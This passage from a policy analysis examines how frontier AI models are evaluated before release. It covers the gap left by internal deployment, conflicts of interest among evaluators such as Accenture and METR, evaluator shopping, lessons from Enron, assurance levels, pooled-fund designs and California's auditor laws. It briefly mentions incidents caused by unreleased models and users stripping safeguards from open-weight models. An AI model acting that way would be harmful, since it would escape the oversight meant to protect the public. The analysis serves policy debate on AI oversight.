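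The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers anyone who deploys a system in American commerce, and it counts publishing the weights as deployment. A foreign company that sells to American customers would have to comply or leave the market. But no American rule can stop people from downloading weights published abroad, and criminals can use those weights against American targets.

A hold on the leading models would still be worthwhile if open-weight models are some months behind, since defenders could use the time to repair their systems. Open-weight models would need a different condition, though. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so a test of those safeguards would mean little. The evaluator should instead test what the model can do with the safeguards removed, and the hold may have to be permanent if the results are alarming.

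**The condition does not cover internal use.** The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, and Warner's first bill applies when a model enters commerce. If a model failed the test, the company could therefore still use it throughout its own business indefinitely. This gap is serious because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. In an open letter to the Senate (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups called for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but reporting a risk doesn't stop a developer from using the model.

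Drug regulation suggests a way to extend the rule to a model's use inside the company. Before testing a new drug on people, a company has to send the FDA its plans and earlier results. It can begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. An AI developer could notify a regulator before letting a new model act on the company's internal systems with little supervision, and describe how it will contain the model. Ordinary research in a sealed environment could continue during the wait. The notice would have to come early, because an evaluator that first sees the model when the company is ready to launch can't undo anything the model has already done inside the company.

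## Who chooses, pays and oversees the evaluators

In the sample release condition, the regulator appoints the evaluator. In practice, AI companies choose most of their own evaluators and can decline to work with them again. This control matters more if a result can delay a release. A company has little reason to care who writes a paragraph in its system card, but a lenient evaluator might save it a great deal of money if a bad report could hold up a launch for a month.

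Even when evaluators are honest, their results can mislead if a company can try several evaluators and choose which results to publish. Suppose three evaluators each catch 80% of hazardous models, and their mistakes are independent. A hazardous model has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the company can try all three and publish only a pass, the chance that it gets at least one pass to publish is 49%.

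Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the top ratings given to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

### How companies can influence evaluators

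An evaluator that earns much of its income from one company can't easily afford to lose that company as a client. Even an evaluator that refuses fees depends on the company for access to its unreleased models, which nobody else can provide.

Free computing is harder to judge. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* notes that AI companies give METR substantial free use of their models for testing. Such access gives an evaluator little beyond the ability to run the tests. Credits it could use for other research would be closer to payment, so evaluators should disclose them separately.

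Companies can also offer better access later. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third also get access much like an employee's.

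SecureBio, which has first-tier access, is checking the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Starting cautiously with an organisation that will handle secrets is reasonable, but it means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to expand those rights. Anthropic could reduce the pressure on SecureBio to please it by publishing the criteria for that decision in advance.

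Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

Evaluators often have ties to the companies they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the companies' staff. Someone who hopes to work for a company, or has friends there, may hesitate to criticise it. But contact is also useful, because employees can tell evaluators where to look for problems.

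OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reposts a CNBC article.

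Few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses access to one company's models loses a large part of its work. But evaluators are also scarce, which gives them some bargaining power, especially now that the six companies in the White House accord must engage auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's two main embedded evaluators have very different ties to the company. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work.

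Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The two companies also agreed to invest in a centre that would design AI products for Accenture's clients. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

On the day Anthropic announced its evaluation deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions. AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other commercial business.

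Anthropic explains the deal by saying that the work is urgent and that no settled funding system exists yet. It says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It also says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the tests. The deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work with other developers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can argue that it passes this test. Even if it received Anthropic's entire $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But a firm can have a strong interest in a partner's success without depending on that partner.

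METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to the Straits Times. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Six of its employees now work at Anthropic, using Anthropic's hardware and office space. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see this team's work.

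METR's ties are more personal. It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

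Gyges's strongest point is about authority, and it applies to any evaluator a company admits voluntarily. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's publication rights, which address part of the criticism. METR can now tell the public about a problem, but it still can't make Anthropic fix the problem or let METR stay.

Critics including David Sacks have also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors. Protos reports, without having checked it, a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Moskovitz says the shares bring "no personal benefit", and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, says the shares did not go to that organisation. METR's stated rule covers AI companies and executives but leaves open how it treats donors who hold shares. METR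 could address this by publishing its major donors' known holdings in the companies it evaluates.

### The warning from Enron

Arthur Andersen is the standard example of a compromised auditor. It approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff worked permanently in Enron's building, and several later took jobs with the company. When an Andersen accounting expert objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

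Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Accenture's size is not much reassurance. The partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it separated in 2000 and had no part in the Enron audit.)

Enron's audit differs from AI evaluation in important ways. Andersen had detailed accounting rules to apply, whereas AI evaluators have few agreed standards. Andersen's failure came to light when Enron ran out of money, but if an AI evaluator misses a hazard, there may be no harm for years, or nobody may trace the harm to the model. Enron's investors could sue Andersen, while the Great American AI Act would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, as Kalkar and colleagues note.

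METR also differs from Andersen because it receives no fees from Anthropic and can publish its criticisms. There is no public evidence that an AI evaluator has changed a finding to please a company. But there is reason to act now, because financial auditors had much clearer rules and still gave in to pressure from their clients.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work.

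AI companies could copy the rule on hiring without waiting for a law. The board committee that the White House accord calls for could choose the evaluators and appoint them for several releases, so that executives couldn't drop an evaluator after a bad report.

### Four levels of assurance

It would also help readers to know how much an evaluator had taken on trust. For this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives.

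| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
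| AAL-3 | More confident conclusions about the company's systems and processes, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters to the result | Not yet feasible |

For example, an AAL-1 auditor might report that the cyber safeguards held, assuming the company had supplied the version it planned to release. An AAL-2 auditor might also examine internal records to see whether executives had received earlier warnings. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had hidden a more dangerous version.

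These levels would make it harder to present a quick test as a thorough audit, but a lenient auditor could still do poor work at any level. Brundage and colleagues therefore also recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new role.

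### Taking the choice away from the company

Kalkar and colleagues go further in their design for independent verification organisations. Companies would pay for assessments but would not choose the assessor:

1. A law requires companies to pay into a common fund. Fees depend on how much assessment work their systems need.
2. An oversight body decides which assessors qualify, and for what kinds of work. It does no assessments itself.
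3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified assessors to submit plans. It checks their expertise and security before comparing prices, and can rotate the work among them.
4. The company can object that an assessor has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but can't choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays the assessor for completing agreed stages of the work. The assessor earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
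6. The oversight body reviews a sample of assessments, some of them chosen at random. It can order more testing at the assessor's expense or withdraw the assessor's status.

Part of the fund would be reserved for retests and second opinions that neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto. Assessors also couldn't sell the companies they assess advice on fixing problems. A company couldn't pass by withholding information, because the assessor could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

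This design deals more directly than disclosure does with companies shopping around for an assessor and assessors fearing the loss of a client. But it would be slow to set up, because most of these bodies don't exist. Choosing an assessor separately for each model could also use up much of the time for testing. The administrator could avoid this by assigning assessors to companies for fixed terms.

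Financially independent assessors can still be biased. An assessor convinced that AI is extremely dangerous might interpret an ambiguous result too harshly, and one who thinks the risks are exaggerated might dismiss it. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. Random reviews and second opinions would help, especially if the reviewers had different views about AI risk.

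### Levies and public money

Other industries already use compulsory fees. Public companies and stockbrokers fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and can face legal action if they don't pay. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their products. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

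A voluntary fund is less secure. Meta set up an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, and initially gave the trust $130 million over six years. Meta can't take this money back, but the board needs more to continue. An AI evaluator funded this way could still worry about the next payment.

A levy seems affordable. If each of the six companies in the accord paid $200 million a year, the rate at which Anthropic expects to invest, the fund would receive $1.2 billion a year. It would be harder to pass a law and set up an administrator that the companies don't control.

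Levies can create pressure too. Critics of the drug fees argue that they make the FDA too concerned with meeting the industry's deadlines. General taxation avoids this but exposes evaluators to budget cuts and changes of government. It also doesn't guarantee access. Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, and both still need a company's consent to test an unreleased model. Any funding law should therefore require companies to give the assigned evaluator access.

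### California's two laws

California has adopted part of this model. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported them, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*. Neither law requires an AI company to get an audit.

Under AB 1405, anyone who conducts a covered audit in California from 1 January 2029 must register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors can't take on a company if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. The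 agency can remove violators from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would raise an obvious question under the law's rule on business interests, but the law might not apply to an ordinary pre-release test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. It covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

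California's SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations. To join it, auditors must demonstrate their expertise to the agency, and they must then report each year on their methods and on funding relevant to their independence. Companies still choose these organisations and pay them directly rather than through a pooled fund.

The legal protection for companies became much weaker as the bill progressed. In an early version, approved organisations would certify AI systems, and certification could protect developers in civil suits through a legal presumption (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB813*). By January 2026, the bill also proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm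 from a model. Mondaq notes that the exact meaning of this wording is unclear, but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for designation by 1 May 2027. He also asked for recommendations on whether these organisations should work inside frontier AI companies and verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The laws may therefore be a first step towards compulsory assessment.

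### Whether legal protection rewards leniency

The main objection to protecting certified companies is that they would look for the easiest certificate. The flagged model in the first worked example has a 25% chance of doing 100 units of harm. If the company expects to pay for half of any harm, releasing the model would cost it 12.5 units on average, compared with 8 for delay, so it should wait. If a more lenient assessor certifies the model and this halves what the company would have to pay, release would cost it only 6.25 units on average. The company then has a reason to release the model, although the expected harm to society is still 25 units.

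Supporters can reply that few companies will volunteer for a demanding audit without something in return, particularly since a bad report could help someone sue them. The state can also withdraw an assessor's designation, so an assessor that certifies dangerous models risks losing its business. A strict assessor's certificate also weakens the threat of a lawsuit less than a lenient one's would, because it mostly protects companies whose models are safer.

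This is a reasonable case for some protection, but withdrawing a designation only works if the state notices the leniency, which may take years. The early version of SB 813 risked giving strong protection to companies that had chosen their own assessors. The final version is safer because a victim can argue in court that the audit was weak, and a judge or jury can give it little weight. Stronger protection would be easier to justify if an independent fund assigned the assessor and the company had fixed every serious problem the assessor found.
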